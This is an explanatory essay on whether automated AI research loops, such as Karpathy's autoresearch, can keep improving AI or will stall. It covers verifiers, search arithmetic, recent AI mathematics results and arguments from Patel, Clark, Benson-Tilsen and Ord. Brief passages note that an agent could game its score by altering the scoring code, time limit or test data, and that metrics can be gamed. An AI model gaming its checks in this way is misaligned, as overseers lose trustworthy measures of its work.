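# Whether automated AI research by language models can hit a wall

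## How an automated research loop works and what would count as a wall

In an automated research loop, an AI proposes a change, runs an experiment to test it, scores the result and uses the score to choose its next attempt. In machine learning, the AI usually studies another AI model by changing the program that trains it and measuring whether the trained model improves. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI companies have begun to give this kind of work to their own systems, although people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers disagree about whether such loops can keep improving AI or will hit a wall. Part of the disagreement is over the word "wall", which can mean a permanent ceiling, a temporary stall or a gradual slowdown.

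The AI that makes the proposals is a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This training enables it to write prose and computer code. On its own, it takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software around it lets it act in repeated steps, reading files, running a program and using the output to pick its next action, until it meets a stopping condition. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this software the harness in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. The harness includes the instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules, and the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

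### One cycle of autoresearch

The simplest well-known loop is *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code repository by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees. Three files matter in it. The first holds the data preparation and scoring code, which nobody changes during a run. The second is the training script, which the agent may rewrite freely. The third is a page of plain-English instructions written by a human.

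1. The agent reads the best version of the training script so far, along with its instructions and the results of earlier experiments.
2. It decides on a change and edits the script. It may alter the design of the network, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training), the amount of text per training step, or anything else in the file.
3. The script trains a small language model from scratch for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor.
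4. The scoring code measures the new model's prediction error on text that was not in its training data. This is the held-out loss, and lower is better.
5. If the loss beats the previous best, the change stays and the next cycle starts from it. If not, the agent goes back to the earlier script.

At five minutes a run, this comes to about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight.

Autoresearch measures held-out loss in bits per byte. Each token in the held-out text adds a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. The penalty is one bit if *p* is one half and ten bits if *p* is about one in a thousand. The score is the sum of these penalties divided by the length of the text in bytes. Raw text takes eight bits per byte, and the unmodified script scores about 1.1. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between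 models that split text into pieces of different sizes.

The restrictions on the agent matter as much as its freedoms. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reproduces a task instruction for the same repository that forbids the agent to change the scoring code, the time limit or the amount of test text. Changing any of these could improve the score without improving the model. A run that crashes, runs out of memory or exceeds the time limit counts as a failed experiment, unless the cause is an obvious bug that the agent can fix quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the design's success to a single unambiguous score and a short time limit, which reduces the time lost to any one bad idea. However, the loop looks for the best model that one machine can train in five minutes, so a change that helps only in long training runs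 will look like a failure.

Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported for Fortune that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. This second test is more informative because it suggests that the changes were not specific to one tiny model. It is still thin evidence about the largest systems, because Autoresearch deals with 630 lines of code and the training code of a leading model is larger by orders of magnitude. The agent also tuned a smaller and weaker model rather than itself, so its discoveries would lead to a more capable agent only if somebody used them to train its successor.

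### Verifiers and search

Step 4 of the cycle depends on a verifier, meaning any procedure that scores or accepts a result without human judgement. Examples are a measured training loss, a test suite for software, a checker for mathematical proofs and the result of a game. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" more narrowly, for checks with guarantees of soundness, and call a trained or prompted model that gives marks a "judge". A task is verifiable if it has a trustworthy verifier that takes little time and compute to run. Lowering the loss of a small model in five minutes is such a task. No such verifier is known for deciding whether a research question deserves a year of work. Kahn quotes Karpathy as claiming that the method applies to any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a stand-in needing less compute, such as training a smaller network.

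Search means making many attempts and keeping those that the verifier scores highest. The attempts can be independent, or each can build on earlier winners, as in autoresearch. Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, describe Karpathy's loop as hill climbing, which tries a change to the current version and keeps it only if the score improves. Evolutionary search keeps a population of good attempts and makes new ones by varying or combining them, so an approach that currently scores second-best can still lead to later improvements.

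This kind of automated search is older than language models. Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years to tune models automatically. Kahn says the difference is that AutoML systems tend to choose changes by random variation or evolutionary rules, while an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. So the language model proposes better changes, but the verifier still determines which ones are kept.

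Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses the same kind of verifier to train the model. The model produces many outputs, the verifier marks them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the accepted ones more likely. The model then makes better attempts next time, whereas search produces a better script, proof or program but leaves the model unchanged. A laboratory can alternate between the two methods.

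### Three meanings of "wall"

A hard wall is a level of capability that an automated research loop cannot pass however much computing it is given. No finite experiment can fully establish one, since another tenfold increase in computing might always bring progress. Good evidence would be a score that stays flat over repeated runs from different starting points, even as the number of experiments grows by several factors of ten. It would also require proof that a better result is possible, such as one found by human researchers. Without that proof, a flat score may only mean that the loop has reached the best possible result. For example, no model can reduce its average error in predicting text below the text's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, so a loop that reached that limit would have succeeded.

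On a plateau, a given loop stops improving, but a change of method, model or budget might restart it. A hard wall can look the same until someone tries such a change. Qu and Lu's experiment gives a small example. They ran the ordinary loop on Karpathy's benchmark three times, with 30 attempts per run, and it lowered the loss by an average of 0.009 bits per byte. They then let the same language model read the loop's code and write new search procedures for it, such as a rule against returning to options that the loop had recently tried. The average gain rose to 0.045. The records of the runs suggest that the ordinary loop had kept going back to the same few directions. These results call for some caution because one of the three improved runs gained only 0.011, the added procedure used extra computing, and the unmodified script's score varied by chance by 0.020 between repeats, more than the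 ordinary loop's average gain. Even so, the other two improved runs gained 0.058 and 0.065, well outside that variation, without a better model.

More budget alone may do little for a loop in this state. In *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), an agent modified the weights of a small model that handles images and text to fix weaknesses such as reading handwriting poorly. On English handwriting, it had settled on its edit by the sixth pass. Larger runs spent 27% to 68% of their passes rechecking the result against held-out data and seldom produced a new idea. Extra budget did help when the model had many separate faults. The comparison is loose because most of the larger and smaller runs also differed in other settings.

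Diminishing returns means that progress continues, but each further gain takes more research effort than the last. For example, the first 1% improvement might take ten experiments, the next thirty, and the one after that a hundred. A loop with diminishing returns can still pass any level with enough effort, though it may become too expensive to run.

Shrinking gains can still lead to a ceiling if they shrink fast enough. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a series of AI systems, each designing the next, in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Those gains compound to a total of no more than about 21% above the starting level. If the gains instead run 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, with the *n*-th equal to 10% divided by *n*, there is no ceiling, although doubling the starting level takes some six hundred generations.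 The two sequences are identical for two generations and differ by less than one percentage point in the third, so early measurements of a slowing loop would give little evidence of whether it was heading for a limit.

### A wall for which system?

A claim about a wall must also specify what hits it. The narrowest claim is about one system, with a particular model, harness, verifier and budget. Such walls are probably common and mean little, since Qu and Lu improved a loop's results severalfold by rewriting its search procedure without changing the model.

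A wall for language models as a class would be a much larger finding. The evidence for it would be that many models, of different sizes and from different developers, all stopped at about the same level in every harness anyone tried, while human researchers or another kind of AI went past it. One language model that got past that level would refute the claim of a wall there.

The broadest claim is that no automated loop of any design could pass some level. Tests of existing systems cannot show this, because a future system may be designed differently. Showing it would require an argument from something all such loops share, such as their dependence on a verifier. Existing evidence is also narrow, since nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed concern what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard. Loops that also rewrite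 that standard are rare, so there is little evidence about where they would stop.

### Limits that nobody disputes

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out that there must be some ceiling, because a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms and one of them must be the best. They think this ceiling is probably far above the first AI systems able to do all AI research, but they say its height is very difficult to determine and that other limits may be well below it.

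Physics sets bounds on the hardware too. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that a conventional computer must spend to erase one bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses it to estimate a rough ceiling for chips. The limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, or 3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per joule if each operation takes ten erasures. Chips at the time performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for an improvement of about three millionfold. The same note estimates that software could improve efficiency by a further factor of around 10¹², within a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵. The software estimate is much less certain, since it rests on a comparison with the computing that a human brain does over a lifetime of learning and on guesses about how far one could improve on the brain. Progress could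 slow long before it reached any of these bounds.

Such remote limits do not settle the practical question of whether a nearer limit lies below or close to the level of the best human researchers. If it lies below, people will still be needed for whatever the loops cannot do. If it lies close to that level, a laboratory could automate its research and gain the speed and numbers of a very large staff, none of them much better than today's best scientists. A limit far above human level would leave room for what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts. One group expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected a plateau with AI still short of human performance in at least some key areas. The report notes that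 when nobody has yet met a ceiling, it is hard to tell whether there is none or whether it has not yet taken effect.

Three positions recur in the debate. The first is that search makes a lasting wall unlikely. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for an argument of this kind. The second is that search will stall where research needs new insight or where nothing can reliably score the work. The same post cites Cindy Wu for a view closer to this one. The third is that returns will keep falling but there will be no wall.

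## The case that search makes a wall unlikely

The argument that search can keep automated AI research moving has five premises:

1. AI research has scores to climb. A laboratory can measure whether a change to a model's design, data or training has helped.
2. Most gains in the field are small, or combine ideas that researchers already know.
3. If each attempt has some chance of success, and a reliable verifier picks out the successes, enough attempts will produce one.
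4. Laboratories can train the model that makes the proposals on its own successes, so that later attempts succeed more often.
5. Laboratories have enough computing to pay for the attempts.

If all five premises are true, a loop that stalls can usually restart with more attempts or a better-trained model. Premise 3 follows from probability theory. The other four are factual claims about AI research, which supporters of the argument defend in different ways. Dwarkesh Patel cites AI's recent results in mathematics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that most work on AI is routine.

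### Patel's analogy with mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best human experts, most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

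Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023, by Patel's account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Patel attributes such results to the models' persistence and their knowledge of many fields, which lets them apply a method from one field to a problem in another. Patel thinks AI progresses in much the same way, and adds that researchers could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

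Patel expects this kind of work to be more valuable in machine learning than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand mathematical objects, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains a smarter model or uses less computing, which is valuable even if nobody can explain why it works. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, though he expects practical value to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. By contrast, an AI company could immediately use a change that lowers a model's training cost by 1%.

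The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

Cindy Wu instead objected to premise 1, arguing that most of the work of building general AI lies in defining a metric that a system can improve on without gaming it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that researchers already have many "verifiable proxies" for general progress. These include held-out loss, how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and how soon a system trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel also argues that real advances in learning methods improve many scores at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve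 machine translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on high-school mathematics and simple coding, and these models are now useful far more widely.

This reply is right that held-out loss guides much of the work on training language models. Its examples of methods that spread to new fields are weaker evidence, because people remember those methods and forget the ones that improved only one benchmark. An automated research loop has to tell the two kinds apart when it finds them, using only their scores.

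### The mathematical results of 2026

The pace of discovery in mathematics changed within a few months. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the evaluation group METR, looked at long-standing lists of open problems, including Hilbert's, Smale's and the Millennium Prize list, and counted three problems that people had solved with AI that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture. At about the same time, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade.

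OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a far larger release on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it covered 372 open problems, fully solving 63% of them and solving special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in research mathematics.

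One of the October results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of one half. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a thin region whose width shrinks towards zero. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself with internal Claude models, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

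To measure the overall pace of solutions, the same post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It finds that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 through 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The ranking favors famous problems over important but obscure ones, but because it includes problems that remain open, it isn't limited to those an AI company chose to announce.

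Most of the results are general proofs, in which every step of a long chain has to be correct. This makes the results more relevant than if they were mainly counterexamples, which suit search well because a single one disproves a general claim. Patel concedes that AI's progress has leaned towards tasks such as finding counterexamples, but djbinder finds that they made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 78 out of 372, or 21%.

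Some evidence also suggests that the models succeed by combining known ideas. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to the October release. One of them, Roman Sauer, found his favorite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with a related object from another branch of mathematics, which is the kind of matching across fields that Patel describes. But this is one mathematician's account of two solutions, and Sauer also called them deeply creative, so it does little to show whether the models recombined known ideas or had new insights.

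The October results give weaker support to the idea that a large number of attempts is enough. OpenAI said that a single prompt to a single agent produced most of them, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. An agent may try and discard many ideas while it reasons, so each attempt still involves search. But one attempt already had a fair chance of solving these problems, so nobody had to run the same problem thousands of times and pick out a lucky success.

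The Navier–Stokes solution is closer to brute force. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), he and Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, discuss how the company used 10,000 agents, which worked through 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Patel estimates that one person would need 4,000 years of full-time thinking to cover as much. Brown explains that models generally do better the longer they think, but that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Running many agents side by side is less efficient, since no single agent holds all the context, but it is much faster. These agents worked together, so the case shows what a large coordinated effort can do, which is a little different from repeated independent attempts.

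### Success rates and missing failures

To apply the argument to a new problem, one needs to know the chance of success per attempt, which a list of solved problems does not give. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, points out that reports of AI's successes in mathematics do not show how common success is among the problems mathematicians care about.

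OpenAI put the token cost of the summer's ten results at about $2,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes this as the total for all ten solutions, while Willison (2026) reads it as the cost of each. Willison also notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. If it had tried ten thousand, each result would have cost far more than either reading suggests.

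Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 results in the October release represent a success rate of about 9%. They estimate, very roughly, that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. The estimate does not cover a few results, including the one on the zeta function, which OpenAI did not obtain by its standard procedure. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the rate probably depends heavily on the choice of problems.

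### Clark's case from routine engineering

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028, which Clark defines as an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. Clark does not expect this in 2026, but thinks a model well behind the leading ones might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

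Clark thinks AI research is more like building with Lego than like discovering general relativity. Researchers usually take a system that works well, enlarge some part of it, such as the training data or the computing power, fix what breaks, and enlarge it again. They also run many variations of existing experiments with different settings. Clark calls the bulk of this "meat and potatoes" engineering. Clark cites the transformer and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a large network for each token, as ideas that transformed the field, but such ideas are rare, and between them the field advances through routine work. So although Clark thought in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, Clark argues that it might not need to, because an uncreative system could still improve itself, though more slowly than a creative one.

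Part of Clark's evidence comes from a task in which Anthropic asks its models to make the training program for a small language model run as fast as possible on an ordinary processor. The average speedup was 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times with Opus 4.5 in November, 30 times with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The task suits search unusually well because it has an exact score and many separate ways to save time. Each of the later figures also came from a newer model, so the series shows what better models can do but gives little evidence of how far one fixed model would get with more attempts.

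Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, a test in which they further train small language models to raise the models' scores on benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and health. Clark reports that the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions trained by human researchers. This task is also scored automatically, so automatic scoring alone was not enough for agents to match people.

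Clark was cautious about mathematics. Researchers had run a Gemini model on about 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection and obtained 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. Clark also saw a weak sign against machine creativity in the fact that nothing had matched Move 37, a famously unexpected move that the program AlphaGo played ten years earlier. The results of the summer and autumn, which came after Clark wrote this, weaken that sign further.

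Search can also widen the range of what researchers try. In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) argues that AI training is currently limited by the algorithms people can discover and explore. Yang reports that an AI with enough compute can search more configurations of learning algorithms than researchers could explore by hand. A wider search is more likely to include a good configuration, although the loop still has to recognize it.

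In an older version of the argument, larger models and more computing power first make language models at least marginally useful for research. Laboratories then run many of them in parallel to search for better algorithms and network designs. Training the new designs at full scale produces more capable automated researchers, and the cycle repeats. The first automated researchers need only be minimally competent, as long as laboratories can run many copies of them.

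The case for search depends on better algorithms being within reach. One reason to think they are is that people learn from far less data than language models do. A person hears or reads something like a billion tokens while growing up, and leading models train on thousands of times as many. Learning from far less data is therefore possible, but the method may be hard to find, and it might still use just as much computing.

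### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For a small *p*, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/*p* attempts. The table uses an illustrative price of $50 per attempt.

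| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | $150 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | $150 billion |

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, a loop has a 37% probability of finding nothing in 10,000 attempts. A person who failed that many times would reasonably conclude that the task was impossible, but another 20,000 attempts would probably succeed. In this sense, enough attempts can overcome any wall as long as *p* is above zero. A laboratory can make them quickly because independent attempts can run at the same time. At five minutes each, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, 30,000 experiments would take one processor about a hundred days and a hundred processors about one day.

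For small improvements to small models, each experiment's actual chance of success is much higher than the lower rows of the table show. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, or about one in 35. If that rate held, a night of 100 experiments would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one improvement. The rate would eventually fall, because a loop uses up the easy changes first.

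### Why partial credit matters

Many advances need more than one change. Suppose a better training method needs two, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one right. If the score improves only when both are present, an attempt has a one in a million chance of success, so the loop needs a million attempts on average. If each change improves the score alone, the loop can find the first in about 1,000 attempts, keep it, and find the second in about 1,000 more, for a total of about 2,000.

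The gap widens with each added step. For *k* steps that each have a chance *p*, the expected number of attempts is 1/*p*^*k* if the score improves only when all the steps are in place, and *k*/*p* if it improves with each step. Three steps at one in 1,000 would take a billion attempts on average in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Similarly, a combination lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but a thief would need at most 30 tries if each dial clicked at its correct digit.

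Karpathy's experiment shows how much a loop can benefit from partial credit. The agent found 20 helpful changes in only 700 experiments because it could score each change separately and build on each success. If it had put 20 changes into a single edit, and each had the same one-in-35 chance of helping, the probability that all 20 would help would be about one in 10³¹, which is too low for any conceivable amount of computing to overcome.

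Mathematics offers another kind of partial credit. A long proof consists of smaller statements that a model can prove separately, and it can keep the useful ones even if the larger proof fails. OpenAI's October release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof relies on two other new results in the release, and that four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function.

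The second premise matters so much to the argument because it affects how much search a large advance takes. If most advances in AI consist of small steps that each help a little, the number of attempts needed for a large advance is roughly the sum of the attempts needed for each step. If an advance consists of parts that are useless until they are all in place, those numbers are multiplied together instead.

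### Training on successes

So far *p* has stayed fixed, but reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards can raise it. In a simple version, the verifier marks each attempt in a batch 1 or 0, and training makes that attempt more or less likely in proportion to its mark minus the batch average. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the average is 0.001, so the success gets a weight of 0.999 and each failure gets −0.001. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards whatever the successful attempt did. If every attempt fails, all the marks equal the average and the model learns nothing.

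Training between rounds of search can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. For example, a loop might start with *p* at one in 10,000 and collect 100 successes in each round before training. The first round takes about a million attempts. If training doubles *p* each time, the second round takes half a million, the third a quarter of a million, and so on. Ten rounds take just under two million attempts in total, after which the model succeeds about one time in ten. Without training, the same 1,000 successes would take about ten million attempts, and the model would still succeed only one time in 10,000.

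This result depends on the assumed doubling. If each round raised *p* by only 10%, ten rounds would take about 6.8 million attempts and leave the model with a one in 3,900 chance of success. Training also helps most on tasks similar to those the model has already solved, although the spread of reasoning models from school mathematics to other work, which Patel cites, suggests that the benefit can reach further. To solve a problem on which the model's chance is close to zero, the loop needs a series of easier problems in which success on each raises the chance of solving the next.

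Success rates in mathematics have gone up as models have improved. The Gemini project that Clark describes solved about 2% of its problems, and OpenAI's October run obtained results on 9% of the problems in a list that Leech and colleagues call major open problems. The comparison is loose because the companies, problems and budgets differed, and it can't show how much of the rise came from training on verified successes.

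### What the arithmetic needs

The first condition is that *p* is far enough above zero for search to be practical. Almost any system has a *p* above zero. A program that typed 100 characters at random could in principle write any change of that length, but its chance of typing a particular one is about one in 10¹⁹⁸. Language models make search practical because their proposals are far better than random typing. For an unsolved problem, though, it is hard to know whether a model's chance of success on each attempt is one in 10,000 or one in 10³⁰, because either would usually produce 1,000 failures in a row.

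An average success rate does not settle this either. If each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems had a 9% chance of success, 31 attempts at each would succeed on about 95% of them. But further attempts would add nothing if the model was certain to succeed on 372 problems and had no chance on the rest. The truth is presumably somewhere between, and one attempt per problem cannot show where. Repeated attempts may also be similar. Qu and Lu's loop kept returning to the same few directions, so its 30 attempts explored much less than 30 independent ones would have.

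The verifier must also be accurate, and more so the rarer success is. If *p* were one in 10,000, a verifier that wrongly accepted one failure in 1,000 would pass about ten bad results for every good one.

Next, the attempts must be affordable. An experiment on a small model could plausibly cost $50. But if an idea can be tested only in a training run that costs $1 million, and each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, then a 95% chance of at least one success costs $30 billion. Even at $50 an attempt, if the chance were one in a trillion, the same 95% would cost $150 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year and would in effect be a wall. Laboratories can lower the cost by testing ideas on small models first, provided that what helps a small model also helps a large one.

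Finally, each step of an advance must measurably improve the score on its own. Some changes make a model worse until a second change is added, so a loop that keeps only improvements will discard the first. Evolutionary search can keep a few of these worse versions, but the score doesn't show which ones are worth keeping. Other changes help by less than the random variation between training runs. Averaging repeated runs can reveal them, but the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many.

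## The case that search stalls without new insight

People who expect automated research to stall usually accept that repeated attempts make success more likely, but dispute the numbers used to calculate the odds. They think the next large advance in AI depends on an insight that a language model is very unlikely to have, or that an automated research loop would not recognize. Much of this debate predates the mathematical results of summer and autumn 2026, which undercut some of the skeptics' evidence but not all of it.

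### Ideas too improbable to find

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen states this view in detail in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski about whether AI far beyond human ability could arrive by 2030. Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs several algorithmic ideas, which computing power alone does not supply. Evolution found these ideas through an enormous search, with feedback on how well each set of genes built a mind over a whole lifetime. Human researchers have found only a few of them.

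He accepted that AI can speed up what the labs already do, but said the missing ideas are not things "you can just crank out at 10x the rate" with ten times the spare time. Most people, he argued, never have such an idea, and a rare genius has several. He doubted that AI would more than double the speed of the research that matters, and put the chance that the labs' current work would lead to general AI by 2030 at under 4%.

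Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons why a language model is poorly suited to supplying such ideas. The first is its training data. Mathematicians rarely write down their failed attempts or the combinations of ideas they drop after a few seconds, so the papers a model trains on contain the discoveries but little of the process that led to them. The second is the kind of feedback that AI research provides. Evolution could favor a genetic change whose benefit to a person's thinking took twenty years to appear. Laboratories mostly test changes in small training runs and on short tasks (Karpathy's five-minute experiments are an extreme case), so they find the improvements that show up quickly.

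This argument is about *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds. A language model concentrates its proposals around methods it has read about, which greatly raises *p* when the answer is a variation on one of them. Because the probabilities of all proposals add up to one, unfamiliar proposals become less likely. Suppose that one proposal in a million departs from known methods, and that one in a million of those contains the missing idea. Then *p* is one in a trillion, far too low for any laboratory to run enough attempts, and training could not raise it without successes to learn from.

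One commenter on *Do confident short timelines make sense?* suggested that better methods may mostly reduce the number of attempts a discovery takes. Benson-Tilsen replied that a laptop running a random Python script every five minutes would eventually produce general AI too. He added that all people have the basic mechanisms of intelligence, so a large enough population will include a few who make discoveries. But if current models all lack the same mechanism, a million of them will fail in the same way.

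Demski's main reply is that AI research forgives failure. He compares it to "whack-a-mole with infinite retries", in which researchers meet each new limitation by trying fixes until one works, and can tell that it works by testing it. He also thinks the ceiling on language models has been rising:

- A model that only imitates human text can at best do what people have recorded in large amounts.
- Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognize as good, which is often better than what they can produce.
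- Training with a verifier raises it again, to whatever a program can check.

Demski argues that a model without original ideas could still work out a great deal by combining what people already know. He thinks this would achieve a lot in AI because so many ideas have never been properly tested. A professor's design for an intelligent system might take graduate students thirty years to build, and AI that writes code reliably could cut that to weeks. Researchers would also learn sooner which designs fail, which would help them come up with better ideas.

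Allowing retries does not answer Benson-Tilsen, because an idea with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success would take too many attempts to be practical, however many the rules allow. The argument about untried combinations is stronger, because these could supply ideas with a much higher *p*. Whether they would be enough depends on how far the needed ideas are from existing ones, which neither side could measure. Benson-Tilsen says he bases his view mainly on prior expectation. Demski had put the chance of an intelligence explosion by about 2030 at 50%, and lowered it to about 30% by the end of the debate.

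Some of their evidence is now out of date. In July 2025 both agreed that language models did badly on new problems. Demski had found that they could explain textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the answer usually contained a hidden logical error, and newer models only made the error harder to spot. By November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and hundreds of less famous results, so their claim no longer holds for proofs.

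Benson-Tilsen's forecasts have held up better, partly because he did not predict that models would fail at proofs. He predicted that in the next few years language models probably would not come up on their own with many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match 2025 models with a three-hundredth of the training data. The 2026 results arguably refute the second forecast, if mathematics counts as science. They do not refute the first unless mathematicians start using new concepts that came from the models.

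### Asking questions and opening new fields

Toby Ord's essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) discusses the gap between proofs and concepts. It appeared just after OpenAI published its ten results, and before the Navier–Stokes problem was solved and the Riemann hypothesis was proved. Ord describes machines taking over parts of mathematics for a century. Computers took over numerical calculation, which had filled about half the working lives of eminent mathematicians, and later much of the work of solving equations. He says AI is now taking over proof, which leaves two activities he considers deeper, choosing which questions to ask and inventing new fields.

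His argument about questions starts from the number of possible mathematical statements, which grows exponentially with their length. If one line of a journal has room for 80 symbols chosen from a set of 50, for example, there are about 10¹³⁶ possible lines, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still not reach most of the interesting ones before the stars burned out. Adding a perfect judge of which statements are interesting would not solve the problem, because the judge would spend all its time on worthless ones. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while generating at most a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

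This rules out blind enumeration, but language models propose statements that resemble what mathematicians write, and nobody knows how good their questions could become. Ord accepts that there is very little evidence either way. He is doubtful because no good benchmark exists for asking questions, so laboratories have no verifiable reward for training the skill. A model would have to pick it up as a by-product of reading mathematics or learning to prove things.

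Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the matching yes-or-no question contains 199 of them and the answer supplies the last one. This neatly shows that a well-chosen question contains a lot of information, but it is a poor measure of difficulty, since the answer to the Riemann hypothesis was also a single bit and took 167 years to find.

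New fields are even harder to plan for. Ord points out that nothing prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing probability theory, yet it appeared only in the seventeenth century. Someone could have explained the main ideas of curved, higher-dimensional and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but mathematicians took another two thousand years to find them. The obstacle in these cases was thinking of the idea, rather than missing background knowledge or a long proof, as one would expect if *p* was very small for every mathematician who might have had it.

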